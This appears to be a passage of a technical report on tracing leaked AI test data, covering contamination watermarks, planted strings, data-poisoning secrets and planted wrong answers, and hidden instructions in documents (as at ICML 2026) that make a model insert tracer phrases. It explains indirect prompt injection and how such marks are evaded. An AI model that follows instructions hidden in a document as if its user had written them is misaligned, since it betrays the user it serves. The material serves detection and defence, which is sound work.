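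At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The text's *likelihood* is the product of the probabilities given to the tokens that actually follow. *Perplexity* expresses this as an average per token, and is low when the model predicts the text well. Training on a text lowers its perplexity, but hardly at all if the text is a single question seen once. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) tried five standard tests of whether a model had seen a particular question, and all of them did about as well as guessing. A developer therefore has to add up small effects over many questions, or plant something that a model learns more easily.

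### Ranking a planted string among decoys

Suppose Contractor B's copy contains a random string of 32 digits. The developer generates 999 more strings in the same way, gives them to nobody, and measures the likelihood that the suspect model assigns to each of the 1,000. If the model never saw Contractor B's string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so a first place gives a p-value of 0.001 (the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the string). This requires no assumptions about the model, because the developer chose the strings at random.

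With twelve recipients and 999 decoys each, the chance that at least one recipient's string ranks first without having been used in training is about 1.2 per cent. Meeting the 1 in 10,000 standard used above for excerpts requires each string to rank first among about 120,000. Testing that many is practical because the strings are short.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced an early version of this test in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), to measure how readily models memorise secrets in their training data. They defined a string's *exposure* as

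exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank).

Ranking first among 1,000 gives an exposure of about 10, and ranking 500th gives 1. An exposure of *e* or more occurs by chance with probability 2⁻ᵉ, so exposure is a p-value on a logarithmic scale.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted several kinds of strings in the 210 billion tokens used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Strings built from rare tokens were the easiest to detect and strings of random tokens the hardest. Including a rare-token string 16 times instead of once doubled its measured privacy risk.

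They also compared marks that the model saw only once. Random noise added to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model was the easiest to detect, followed by a string of rare tokens. A standard test on ordinary text found nothing. Only whoever trains the model can add the noise, so a developer who hands out text files can't use it.

The benefit of repetition conflicts with the earlier advice to give every question a different tag. The developer can still combine the evidence from 300 different tags by pairing each with a decoy. The model would assign the higher likelihood to the issued tag in at least 180 of the 300 pairs by chance only about 1 time in 3,000. But the tags won't be in the training data if someone extracts only the questions and answers.

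### Green and red words

Wording is harder to leave behind. Researchers call the statistical trace that marked text leaves in a model *radioactivity*. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* produces it by having a language model reword the whole test:

1. Before the model writes each token, a program combines a secret key with the two preceding tokens. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
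2. The program adds an amount δ to the model's score for every green token. With δ = 4, this multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e⁴, or about 55.
3. The model picks the next token, and the program makes a new division for the one after.

One question asked what determines an object's acceleration besides its mass. When reworded without a mark, it had 47 per cent green tokens. The version marked with δ = 4, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", had 73 per cent.

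To test a suspect model, the developer feeds it the marked questions and notes which token it rates most likely at each position. The key shows whether that token is green. The developer counts each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once, because repeats are not independent evidence. If the model never trained on the marked text, each prediction is green with probability ½. The p-value for *s* green tokens among *N* predictions is then

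P(X ≥ *s*), where X has a binomial distribution with *N* trials and probability ½.

The excess of green tokens can be small. After a model had trained on marked questions 16 times, about 53 per cent of its 47,000 scored predictions were green, which was about 1,400 more than expected, or 13 standard deviations.

The researchers trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, adding three marked tests to the data between zero and 16 times. The table gives the p-values, with the rise in the model's score in percentage points in brackets:

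| Times in the training data | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The evidence is stronger when training on the test raises the model's score more. Smaller models needed more repetitions of the test to gain about six points, but once they had, the p-value was again around 10⁻⁵. This suits someone who only wants to know which scores to distrust. A developer tracing a leak also wants to catch leaks that barely raised the score, and radioactivity is likely to miss those.

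A short test gives weaker evidence. If the 300 chemistry questions average 50 tokens, they total 15,000 tokens, about 13 per cent of the length of ARC-Easy. With the same excess of green tokens as on ARC-Easy, eight repetitions would give a p-value of only about 0.05, and 16 would give about 1 in a million. The threshold for each of the twelve recipients is 1 in 120,000, so eight repetitions would fall far short.

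The keys also need checking. Fernandez and colleagues point out that some word sequences are much more common than others, so an unlucky key can give low p-values even on unmarked text. They tried 50 keys for each combination of watermark and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and kept the one that worked best on unmarked text. A developer with a key for each recipient would have to check them all.

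A model's trainer can avoid leaving this trace by training the model only to produce the answers, with the questions as input, so the model never learns to predict the questions' wording. The evaluation's developer could mark the answers instead, but many are too short to hold a mark.

### Released and private versions

Rastogi and colleagues' method, STAMP, looks for a preference between whole versions of a question. The developer has a language model reword each question several times, with a different watermark key for each version. It releases one version and keeps the others private. For question *i*, it then calculates

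*dᵢ* = perplexity of the released version − average perplexity of the private versions.

If the suspect model trained on the released versions, these differences should be negative on average. The test statistic is *t* = *d̄*/(*s*/√*n*), where *d̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of questions.

Because *dᵢ* compares versions of the same question, it isn't affected by some questions being much harder to predict than others. A machine wrote all the versions, which matters because language models tend to assign higher likelihood to machine-written text. Comparing a reworded question with a human original could therefore make a model appear to have trained on the reworded question when it hadn't.

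Rastogi and colleagues continued training a billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens, which included 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with each question appearing only once. The p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ for MMLU to 7 × 10⁻⁶ for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With rewordings that had no watermark, they were between 0.001 and 0.02, so the watermark helps even though STAMP doesn't check for it directly. STAMP found no sign of training on other questions marked with the same keys, which suggests that it detects training on specific questions rather than a general shift toward the words a key favors.

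In a direct comparison, the researchers included each question four times in 2 billion tokens of training data. Radioactivity did not detect the marks, with p-values of 0.61 for ARC-Challenge and 0.13 for MMLU, while STAMP's p-values were extremely small. The marks were weaker than in the table above (δ = 2 instead of 4), which put radioactivity at a disadvantage. But even with the stronger marks, four repetitions of ARC-Challenge had given an unconvincing p-value of 0.06.

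Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, got the opposite result when they fine-tuned models (trained finished models further). They used only 1,000 marked questions and made three passes through them. On Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, radioactivity reached p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower, while STAMP's were between 0.004 and 0.08. Radioactivity seems to work well when the test makes up most of the training data, and STAMP seems to work better when the test is a tiny part of it, but the two studies also used different models and settings.

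Huang and colleagues found a more serious problem with STAMP when they applied it to models that had never seen the marked questions. Across 1,000 random choices of keys, it gave a false alarm on MMLU 15.8 per cent of the time at a significance level of 5 per cent. Limiting the most extreme differences, as Rastogi and colleagues recommend, made false alarms more frequent.

The cause is that the released key can happen to favour common words, which makes every released question slightly easier to predict. The test then treats these 1,000 small effects as independent evidence, although they all come from the same chance choice of key. Using a new set of keys for each question, which Rastogi and colleagues' design allows, should solve this because the chance effects would then average out.

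### When the model returns only text

Most companies that sell access to a chatbot don't let outsiders measure the likelihood the model assigns to a given text. The company could run STAMP or the radioactivity test itself without releasing the model, but the evaluation's developer would have to give the company the confidential questions. A secure enclave like the one in Google's pilot could in principle avoid this.

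Other methods need only the model's answers. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called TRACE. It rewords a dataset so that the text carries SynthID, Google's watermark for machine-written text, then looks for that watermark in the suspect model's output. It scores only the tokens where several continuations were about equally plausible, because a watermark rarely changes a choice that was nearly certain.

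The results were strong but uneven. After three rounds of fine-tuning on marked medical questions and answers, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷², while a slightly larger Phi model gave 0.05. Huang and colleagues reran TRACE on multiple-choice questions, whose answers are too short to hold a watermark, and got a p-value below 0.05 in 36 of 60 runs.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on two datasets, each marked with its own key. The medical key gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹²⁹ on the medical data and 1.0 on GSM8K, and the GSM8K key gave 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ on GSM8K and 1.0 on the medical data. Separate keys therefore need not interfere with each other. However, these datasets had different contents, whereas two recipients' copies of a test contain the same questions.

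Huang and colleagues' own method marks the test with pairs of words:

1. From words that are fairly common in the test, the developer draws 250 random pairs as the key.
2. A language model finds questions that contain one word of a pair. Where it can, it adds the other word or removes the first, so that the two words appear together more often than before. In one question about animal habitats, "activity" became "action by people on the planet".
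3. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 20,000 times to write a question, and measures how strongly the words of every possible pair go together.
4. It compares the 250 pairs in the key with the rest. The p-value is the probability that 250 pairs drawn at random would include at least as many strongly linked ones.

The calculation in step 4 is exact for any model, because it depends only on the random draw of the key. With models fine-tuned on 1,000 marked questions, the method gave a p-value below 0.05 in 58 of 60 runs. But only one of the four models, Gemma-2-9B, typically gave a p-value below the 1 in 120,000 threshold needed for twelve recipients.

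The signal also weakened when the researchers mixed the questions with other text. When the marked questions made up 3.3 per cent of the fine-tuning data, the typical p-value was still below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7 per cent, it was below 0.05 only for the two larger models.

The edits are lighter than a complete rewording, but according to an AI judge they changed the correct answer to about 4 per cent of the MMLU questions. At that rate, every unchecked copy of a 300-question test would have about 12 questions with the wrong answer listed.

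### Planted answers

A developer can also plant something for a model to learn and later query the model to see whether it did. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) do this without putting the secret in the training data. They choose a random prompt and a random response as the secret. They then write 64 texts that contain neither, adjusting the tokens until training on the texts would change a model in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair. They call this indirect data poisoning.

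The tester enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a token has about a 1 in 2,500 probability of passing by chance. Four secrets with five-token responses gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not remove the secrets.

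The method is badly suited to a file of test questions. The texts for four secrets total about 65,000 tokens, more than four times the length of the chemistry test, and they are gibberish. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary quality filter can remove them. The method relies on the texts being hard to notice in an enormous dataset, but anyone would see them in a test file.

*DyePack* (2025) plants wrong answers. For example, every question containing a certain odd phrase might have C as its official answer, whatever the correct one is. The developer chooses the answer for each phrase at random, then later puts the phrases into new questions and checks whether the suspect model favours the assigned answer for each.

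The random draw again makes it possible to calculate the false positive rate. With eight phrases and ten answer options, a model that never saw the planted questions matches at least seven of the eight answers with probability

8 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 7 in 10 million.

This design would be easy to adapt to separate recipients. Every copy could contain the same eight phrases with different answers, which allows 100 million codewords. The chance that any of twelve unused codewords matches in at least seven places is about 9 in a million. The developer could read the codeword just by asking the model multiple-choice questions.

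The weakness of this method is that people can spot the wrong answers. A contractor hired to check the answer key should notice them, and a company that verifies its training data might too. Two recipients who compare their keys would see every planted answer on which they differ. The developer also has to leave the planted questions out of the score, as with dummy items.

The methods compare as follows:

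| Method | What the tester needs from the model | Repetition in successful tests | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked string | Likelihood of a given string | Once for a rare-token string; more is better | Adds strings beside the questions |
| Radioactivity | Most likely token at each position, and a compatible tokeniser | 4 to 16 times, or three rounds of fine-tuning | Rewords every question |
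| STAMP | Likelihood of a given text | Once | Rewords every question |
| TRACE | Written answers | Three rounds of fine-tuning | Rewords questions and answers |
| Word pairs | 5,000 to 20,000 written questions | Three rounds of fine-tuning | Edits parts of questions |
| Indirect poisoning | The 20 most likely tokens at each position | Each planted text about two to five times | Adds unreadable text |
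| DyePack | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Enough for the model to learn each phrase | Adds questions with wrong answers |

### Telling twelve copies apart

None of these studies trained a model on one of several differently marked copies of a test and then tried to identify the copy. STAMP comes closest, because its private versions are rewordings of the same questions under other keys, as other recipients' copies would be. A model trained on Contractor B's copy would not have seen the rewordings in Contractor C's.

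If the developer chose Contractor C's key independently, training on Contractor B's copy gives the model no information about that key. Identifying which copy the model was trained on should therefore not carry a much greater risk of a false accusation than detecting the training, although the developer has to allow for running twelve tests instead of one.

The greater risk is that the tests fail to identify any recipient. If the average effect per question stayed the same, Rastogi and colleagues' p-values for 1,000 questions seen once would rise to between about 0.01 and 0.04 for 300 questions. Reaching a p-value of 1 in 120,000 would take roughly 1,000 to 1,800 questions. These figures come from a small model. Larger models memorise more, but a commercial model also trains on far more data.

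*RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mark in a table of data can identify the table's owner among many candidates, even after a model has been trained on the table. Each of 100,000 simulated owners has a unique mark, a hidden wave-shaped relationship between columns of numbers. When someone trains a generative model on one owner's table and uses it to produce a new table, the wave tends to reappear, because a model that reproduces the data well also has to reproduce the relationships between its columns. Che and colleagues found that their marks survived this process much better than those of seven earlier methods. Test questions contain no such relationship between columns in which to hide a mark.

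For copies that differ at choice sites, the developer can combine STAMP's comparison with the ranking of planted strings. At each site *i*, it calculates

*ℓᵢ* = ln(likelihood of the question with version 1) − ln(likelihood with version 0).

A recipient's score is the sum of these values, with a plus sign where that recipient had version 1 and a minus sign where they had version 0. The developer then scores 120,000 random, unissued codewords in the same way and ranks the recipient's score among them. A model may well assign "Find" a higher probability than "Calculate" everywhere, but this doesn't favour any recipient, because the unissued codewords contain each word equally often on average. The ranking therefore avoids STAMP's problem with lucky keys.

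Choice sites alter much less of the text than a complete rewording, so the estimate of 1,000 to 1,800 questions is probably too optimistic for them. An experiment could settle this:

1. Collect 100 tests of 300 questions each that appear nowhere else in the training data, and prepare twelve copies of each.
2. For 80 of the tests, draw one copy at random and add it to the training data once, four times or 16 times. Leave out the other 20 tests entirely.
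3. Train a model on the result.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which copies were drawn score all 1,200 and name a recipient only where the score passes the threshold.
5. Count the correct names, the wrong names, and the names given for the 20 unused tests.

One training run would be enough for all 100 tests. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten unrelated experiments in a single run and found no significant interference between them, though they warn that experiments on similar behaviour may affect each other. The marked copies would total about 8 million tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of a 10-billion-token dataset. A run of that size took the radioactivity researchers about three hours on 64 graphics processors. Further runs could train the model only on the answers, or on a mixture of two recipients' copies.

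### Rewording before training

The experiment should also include copies reworded before training. The radioactivity researchers cite earlier work showing that training on reworded questions is enough to raise a model's score on the originals. A company could therefore reword a leaked test, which would remove most of the marks in the wording, and still raise its model's score.

Even crude changes to the marked text make the mark much harder to detect. Huang and colleagues randomly deleted 20 per cent of the words in marked MMLU questions before fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on them. The p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.14 for STAMP, from 8 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.016 for radioactivity, and from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.008 for word pairs. None of the higher p-values is low enough to identify one recipient out of twelve.

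The subject of a dummy item survives rewording, so the developer could ask the model about an invented fact that appeared in only one copy. But models learn a fact only after training on it many times. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the training data included 26 million tokens of text about fictional people and things, and the model answered only 25 per cent of the questions about them correctly. A dummy item that appears once in a leaked file would probably leave no detectable trace unless the company fine-tuned the model on the file several times.

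Numbers may be more useful, because the developer can test all the numerical problems together. Suppose 60 problems have different numbers in each copy, and a model solves 60 per cent of new versions that nobody received. It should solve about 36 of the 60 in any copy it hasn't trained on. If it solves 54 of Contractor B's, the probability of that happening by chance is below 1 in a million, provided that Contractor B's numbers don't make the problems easier. The test needs only the model's answers, and would still work if someone had reworded the questions. But a model that already solves nearly all the new versions can't do much better on Contractor B's, so the problems have to be hard for it.

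## Detecting that a recipient gave the data to an AI service

A recipient can paste confidential test data into a chatbot without publishing anything, and the company that runs the chatbot may never train a model on it. The developer then has no leaked text to compare with the recipients' copies and no model trained on the data to test. This kind of misuse is probably common. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules.

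The developer may still be able to detect the upload if the file contains a mark that takes effect when a language model processes the file, usually a hidden instruction. A language model receives a document and the user's request together, and it often follows instructions in the document as if the user had written them. Attackers exploit this to hijack AI assistants, a technique called *indirect prompt injection*. A document's owner can use the same weakness to make a model include a recognisable phrase in anything it writes about the document.

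### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from ICML, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 papers in 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers. Like contractors with a confidential test, the reviewers had unpublished material they were supposed to keep confidential. Some worked under a policy that banned language models entirely, and others could use them to understand a paper or polish a review. No reviewer who asked for the permissive policy was assigned the strict one.

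The organisers describe how they enforced the ban in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*:

1. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, telling any language model that read it to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews of that paper for the two phrases.
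4. A person read every match, to rule out reviewers who had merely reported finding the hidden text.

In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires many authors to review other people's papers. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing under this requirement, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers they had submitted.

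The phrases differed between papers but not between reviewers of the same paper. The organisers knew whom to penalise because each reviewer had submitted the review under their own name. If an unsigned review had appeared on a website, the phrases would have identified the paper but not the person who uploaded it to a model. A developer could easily identify that person by drawing a separate pair of phrases for each recipient, since 170,000 phrases make about 14 billion pairs.

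### Why chance matches are rare

ICML's method came from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, who designed it so that the false alarm rate would not depend on how people write. Suppose a human-written review happens to contain *k* of the *N* phrases on the list. Because the organisers drew the paper's phrase at random, the chance that it is one of those *k* is *k*/*N*. For a set of *R* reviews, the chance of falsely flagging even one (the *family-wise error rate*) is at most

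(*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*_R)/*N*.

Rao and colleagues checked for false flags in 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In one version of their method, the phrase was an invented citation, such as "Baker et al. (2018)", drawn from 109,989 combinations of a common surname and a year from 2014 to 2024. The average review contained 0.032 of these citations by coincidence, or about 320 in all, so the chance of even one false flag across all the reviews was at most 0.3 per cent. Another version used 1,000 rare technical terms. The average review contained 4.6 of these terms, so a simple search for each paper's term would have falsely flagged about 46 reviews.

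Requiring two phrases makes a coincidence much less likely. A review that contained ten phrases from ICML's list would contain 45 of the 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance that it contained its own paper's pair would be about 3 in a billion. The organisers calculated a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for all the reviews under the strict policy. That rate covers only coincidental matches, so they also needed people to read the matches.

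### What the phrases missed

Agarwal and colleagues call the method "not a difficult measure to circumvent" and say that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the PDF to a model and paste its answer into the review form. A reviewer could find the instruction and delete it, or rewrite the model's answer. The method was also public for almost the entire review period.

Many violations probably went undetected. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5 per cent of the strict-policy reviewers who replied said they had used a language model. The 506 flagged reviewers were between 4 and 16 per cent of those under the strict policy, depending on how many of the people willing to accept either policy ended up under the strict one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey counted uses that would leave no phrase, such as asking a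 model to explain a paragraph, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't.

How well a phrase survives depends on what it is. Rao and colleagues hid instructions in white text at the end of papers, asked several models for reviews, and then had a model paraphrase each marked review:

| Phrase | Possible versions | Reviews that contained it | Still there after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
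| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% |
| First five words of the review | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% |
| Rare technical term in quotation marks | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% |

A paraphraser tends to keep citations and quoted terms because they look like content, but it readily changes an ordinary opening sentence. The citation is the easiest of the three to notice, since a careful reviewer might wonder who Baker is.

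Asking a model to look for hidden text was a poor defence in these trials. GPT-4o found the citation instruction in 19 per cent of papers, and the other two models found it in less than 10 per cent. In some cases a model reported the instruction and then followed it anyway when asked for a review. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more likely to detect such instructions or ignore them. Cutting off the last page would also remove the instruction, but placing it earlier made it less effective. When Rao and colleagues put the instruction for the opening words on page 7, GPT-4o followed it only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when it was at the end.

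### When recipients find the instruction

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some reviewers found them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that computer scientist Sören Auer saw some of the instructions after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed that the paper's authors had planted them to influence AI reviewers, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading about them online.

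Sara Atito, another reviewer, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the reviewers' copy of her own paper. If the phrases were the same too, nobody could tell from them which paper a model had read. The false alarm calculation would also fail, because it relies on a separate random draw for each paper. One of the phrases was "The claims of the paper", which many human reviewers might write.

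Auer objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led its use at ICML, replied that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of careless AI-written reviews. Contractors may object less than volunteer reviewers, since companies that pay for confidential work often monitor it. But a contractor who finds an unexplained instruction to an AI model in a file could reasonably treat the file as an attack and refuse to work with it.

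### Choosing which facts the model mentions

*SemTrace*, from August 2026, uses facts from the document instead of fixed phrases. Its hidden instruction tells the model which true details to mention:

1. A language model extracts facts from the paper, each with a supporting quotation, and another model checks that the paper supports them.
2. The program generates eight reviews from an unmarked copy to see which facts a model would mention anyway, and gives preference to the ones that rarely come up.
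3. It arranges 24 facts into 12 pairs. A codeword of six 0s and six 1s selects one fact from each pair.
4. Invisible text on the last page asks the model to include the 12 selected facts at set places in its review, without changing its judgement of the paper.
5. A detector searches the finished review for both facts in each pair and returns 0, 1 or "no evidence". It returns "no evidence" if it finds neither fact, clearly finds both, or can't tell which one the review supports.
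6. If at least 8 of the 12 positions are readable, the review's score is the number of matches with the codeword minus the number of mismatches.

In a guide to a chemistry test, one pair of facts might be that two chemists checked each answer and that a quarter of the questions are about acids. Both are true, so a person who reads the model's summary won't find a false statement in it.

The researchers tested this on papers from two conferences, ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024. Without paraphrasing, the detector identified 100 per cent of the marked reviews for the ICML papers and 98 per cent for the ICLR papers, at a threshold that flagged no unmarked reviews. They chose that threshold using the same reviews, so these rates slightly overstate the detector's accuracy. Marked reviews averaged almost 11 readable positions, compared with fewer than two for unmarked reviews.

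After a neutral paraphrase, which changed the wording and structure but was meant to keep the meaning, the true positive rate fell to 0.68 for ICML and 0.92 for ICLR. The paraphraser mainly dropped facts or made them too vague to recognise. When the detector could still read a position, it read it correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. These identifiers survive paraphrasing much better than word-level codewords, which a complete rewrite erases.

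A second paraphraser, which the researchers warned about a possible unknown watermark, reduced detection less, with true positive rates of 0.98 and 0.94. Neither paraphraser was given the scheme. Someone who knew that the mark was in the choice of facts could ask for a review without minor details, or extract the PDF's text and read the instruction. Recipients can find the instruction in a single copy, whereas they have to compare copies to find choice sites.

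*SemTrace* also tests for only one assigned copy rather than searching a list of recipients. In principle a developer could extend it to twelve recipients, because there are 22 codewords with six 0s and six 1s that all differ from one another in at least six positions. But if only eight positions are readable, two codewords might differ in just two of them, and a single misread position could then produce a tie. Nobody appears to have tested this extension, and the published results come from one model that wrote reviews in a fixed format.

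### Checking files on upload

Hidden phrases and selected facts help only if the model's output reaches the developer. A contractor who asks a chatbot to check an answer key and then corrects two typing errors by hand sends back nothing that contains a mark, so the only other place the developer can look for evidence is the AI service.

Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, propose that AI services check incoming text for hidden identifiers before a model reads it. Each file has its own 128-bit identifier, computed with a keyed hash like the ones in the issuing record. One version adds the identifier to an existing document by replacing ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, inserting zero-width characters, and replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. The other uses a small language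 model to generate a decoy document whose word choices encode the identifier, then adds the zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters. The check succeeds if any one of these encodings survives.

Raz and colleagues tested both versions on 100 files:

| What happens to the text | Existing document | Generated decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine cleaning of unusual spaces and characters | 100% | 99% |
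| Deliberate removal of all suspicious characters | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

They also ran simulated ransomware that used a language model to decide which stolen files were valuable. As soon as the ransomware submitted a marked file, a program between it and the model recognised an identifier and blocked all further requests. The ransomware encrypted nothing. This happened in both defended runs, one for each version.

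This check doesn't rely on the model following a hidden instruction, and it could lead directly to an entry in the developer's register. It requires either the AI company's cooperation or a monitoring program between the recipient and the service. A recipient who runs a model on their own computer bypasses both. An AI developer is unusually well placed to use this check because it can inspect uploads to its own chatbot. To cover a competitor's chatbot, it could use the method's digital signatures, which the competitor could verify with a 32-byte public key, without a list of the developer's files.

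The published version would often miss excerpts because it spreads the zero-width characters across the whole document. Three pasted questions, for example, would contain only a fragment of the identifier. The developer could instead repeat the identifier in every question. Each question would then need 72 zero-width characters, because the identifier and its length code take up 144 bits and each character carries two bits.

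### Web pages that differ for each visitor

A developer that puts its documentation on a website can show every visitor different details and see which version a chatbot repeats. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used this method to find which programs collect web pages for chatbots. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten details, such as a home town, that the server filled in differently for each visitor. The server treated visitors as different if they came from different networks or gave different names for their software.

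After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. They attributed an answer to a visitor only after seeing at least two details unique to that visitor, because a chatbot might guess one. Even the shortest list of details had 4,761 possible values. If a chatbot picked two details at random from lists of that length, both would match the same one of a site's roughly 592 visitors only about 1 time in 38,000. Chatbots don't invent details at random, though. The researchers also discarded numbers and any values they had accidentally given to two visitors.

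They identified sources for 18 of the chatbots, and the other four returned nothing about the sites. Ten of the 18 repeated text that the server had given to a search engine's crawler. Claude, for example, repeated details that only the crawler for Brave's search engine had received. The mark therefore identified whoever first collected the page, which was often not the company that ran the chatbot. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning the sites' content both when the sites were offline and when crawlers were asked to stay away.

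On a password-protected site, the developer could show each recipient's account a version of the text with different details. If a chatbot later repeated the details from one version, the developer would know which account the text came from. But this would mostly detect text that had reached the open web. A document that someone pastes into a private chat does not normally appear in answers to other users, so questioning the chatbot would be unlikely to reveal it.

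### Where these marks belong in evaluation data

A hidden instruction should not go in a test question, because the model under test would read it too. If the question asks for a single letter and the instruction makes the model add two strange phrases, grading software may mark a correct answer wrong. A model that notices the instruction may treat it as an attack and refuse to answer. In a test of resistance to prompt injection, the instruction would add an attack that the test's makers did not intend to measure.

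Zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters have a similar problem, because they change the tokens the model receives. The test software should remove them before sending a question. Removing them also prevents false alarms from permitted use, since evaluators have to send the questions to an AI service to run the test. The identifier would then trigger an alarm only if someone bypassed the software and pasted text straight from the file.

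Hidden instructions are better placed in documents that only people are supposed to read, such as a guide for question writers or the instructions for human graders. They should stay out of grading instructions that an AI grader will use. To detect AI use, a developer also needs writing back from the recipient, such as a grader's comments or an evaluator's report. Putting a different pair of phrases in each recipient's copy might also reveal unauthorised sharing. For example, if a report from Contractor B contains Contractor C's phrases, a model has probably read Contractor C's copy.

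Detection is useful for enforcement only if the agreement states which AI services a recipient may use. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* forbids reviewers to disclose anything about submissions to anyone, "including any unsanctioned LLMs", and this wording would also work in a contract for test data. ICML's permissive policy allowed only services that don't train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it. It also listed permitted and forbidden tasks, but 36.5 per cent of the survey respondents who reviewed under it reported at least one forbidden use. One common reason was uncertainty about which uses were allowed, so a contract should cover specific cases, such as whether a contractor may ask a chatbot to proofread a question.

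The developer should also tell recipients that some documents contain hidden marks, without saying which ones. This could prevent a misunderstanding like Auer's and might deter some people from uploading the documents. It would make the marks easier to evade, but ICML flagged 795 reviews even though its method was public for almost the entire review period.

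## Deciding whether a match justifies an accusation

In the invented register above, dummy item D13 appears on a forum in January, and the developer traces it to copy 7, which was sent to Evaluator E. Before accusing anyone, the developer has to check that the match is sound and then find out whether Evaluator E was involved in the leak, which is usually much harder.

### Checking the match

A match supports an accusation only if the leaked material is genuine. In July 2026, a few months after Alberta's voter list leaked, Elections Alberta (2026) found a website that imitated its own and produced invented names, addresses and elector numbers, none of which came from the real list. Real copies of the list also contain invented names, so anyone who searched such a site for those names might find one by coincidence. A developer should therefore check that a leaked file contains real test questions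 as well as the mark.

Once the stored file's hash matches the one Evaluator E signed, the developer compares the leak with all twelve copies. Ideally, whoever does this doesn't know which recipient is suspected. If D13 points to copy 7 but the wording of the other questions matches copy 3, the text is a mixture, and someone may have added D13 on purpose.

For statistical marks, the false accusation rate has to cover every comparison the developer makes. The thresholds in earlier sections allowed for the number of recipients, but each further search adds another chance of a false match. Suppose a developer checks 20 new models a year for three kinds of mark from each of twelve recipients, which makes 720 comparisons. To keep the chance of naming an innocent recipient below 1 in 10,000 for the year, it should require a p-value below 1 in 7.2 million for each comparison. ICML's error rate likewise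 covered all the reviews under its strict policy.

This calculation gives a p-value of 1 in 7 million, but it only covers coincidental matches. If an employee attaches the wrong file to an email once in every 1,000 deliveries, that mistake is far more likely than coincidence to cause a false accusation. The signed hash guards against it, because Evaluator E would have signed for the file it actually received.

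### Who could have leaked copy 7

Even if the text certainly came from copy 7, Evaluator E may not have leaked it. A subcontractor may have had access to the file, or a thief may have taken it. The thief could be an AI agent that got into Evaluator E's systems while pursuing another task, without being told to take the file. The file may also have come from the developer's own archive.

Somebody could also frame Evaluator E, and some marks are easier to fake than others. A contractor can't guess a random 128-bit identifier, and can't imitate a codeword of several hundred choice sites without seeing the copy it belongs to. A dummy item is much easier to fake, because anyone who has read D13 can type it into another file. A freelancer who works for both Evaluator E and Contractor B could do this from memory. A match on D13 alone is therefore weaker evidence against Evaluator E than a match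 on both D13 and the wording of 100 questions.

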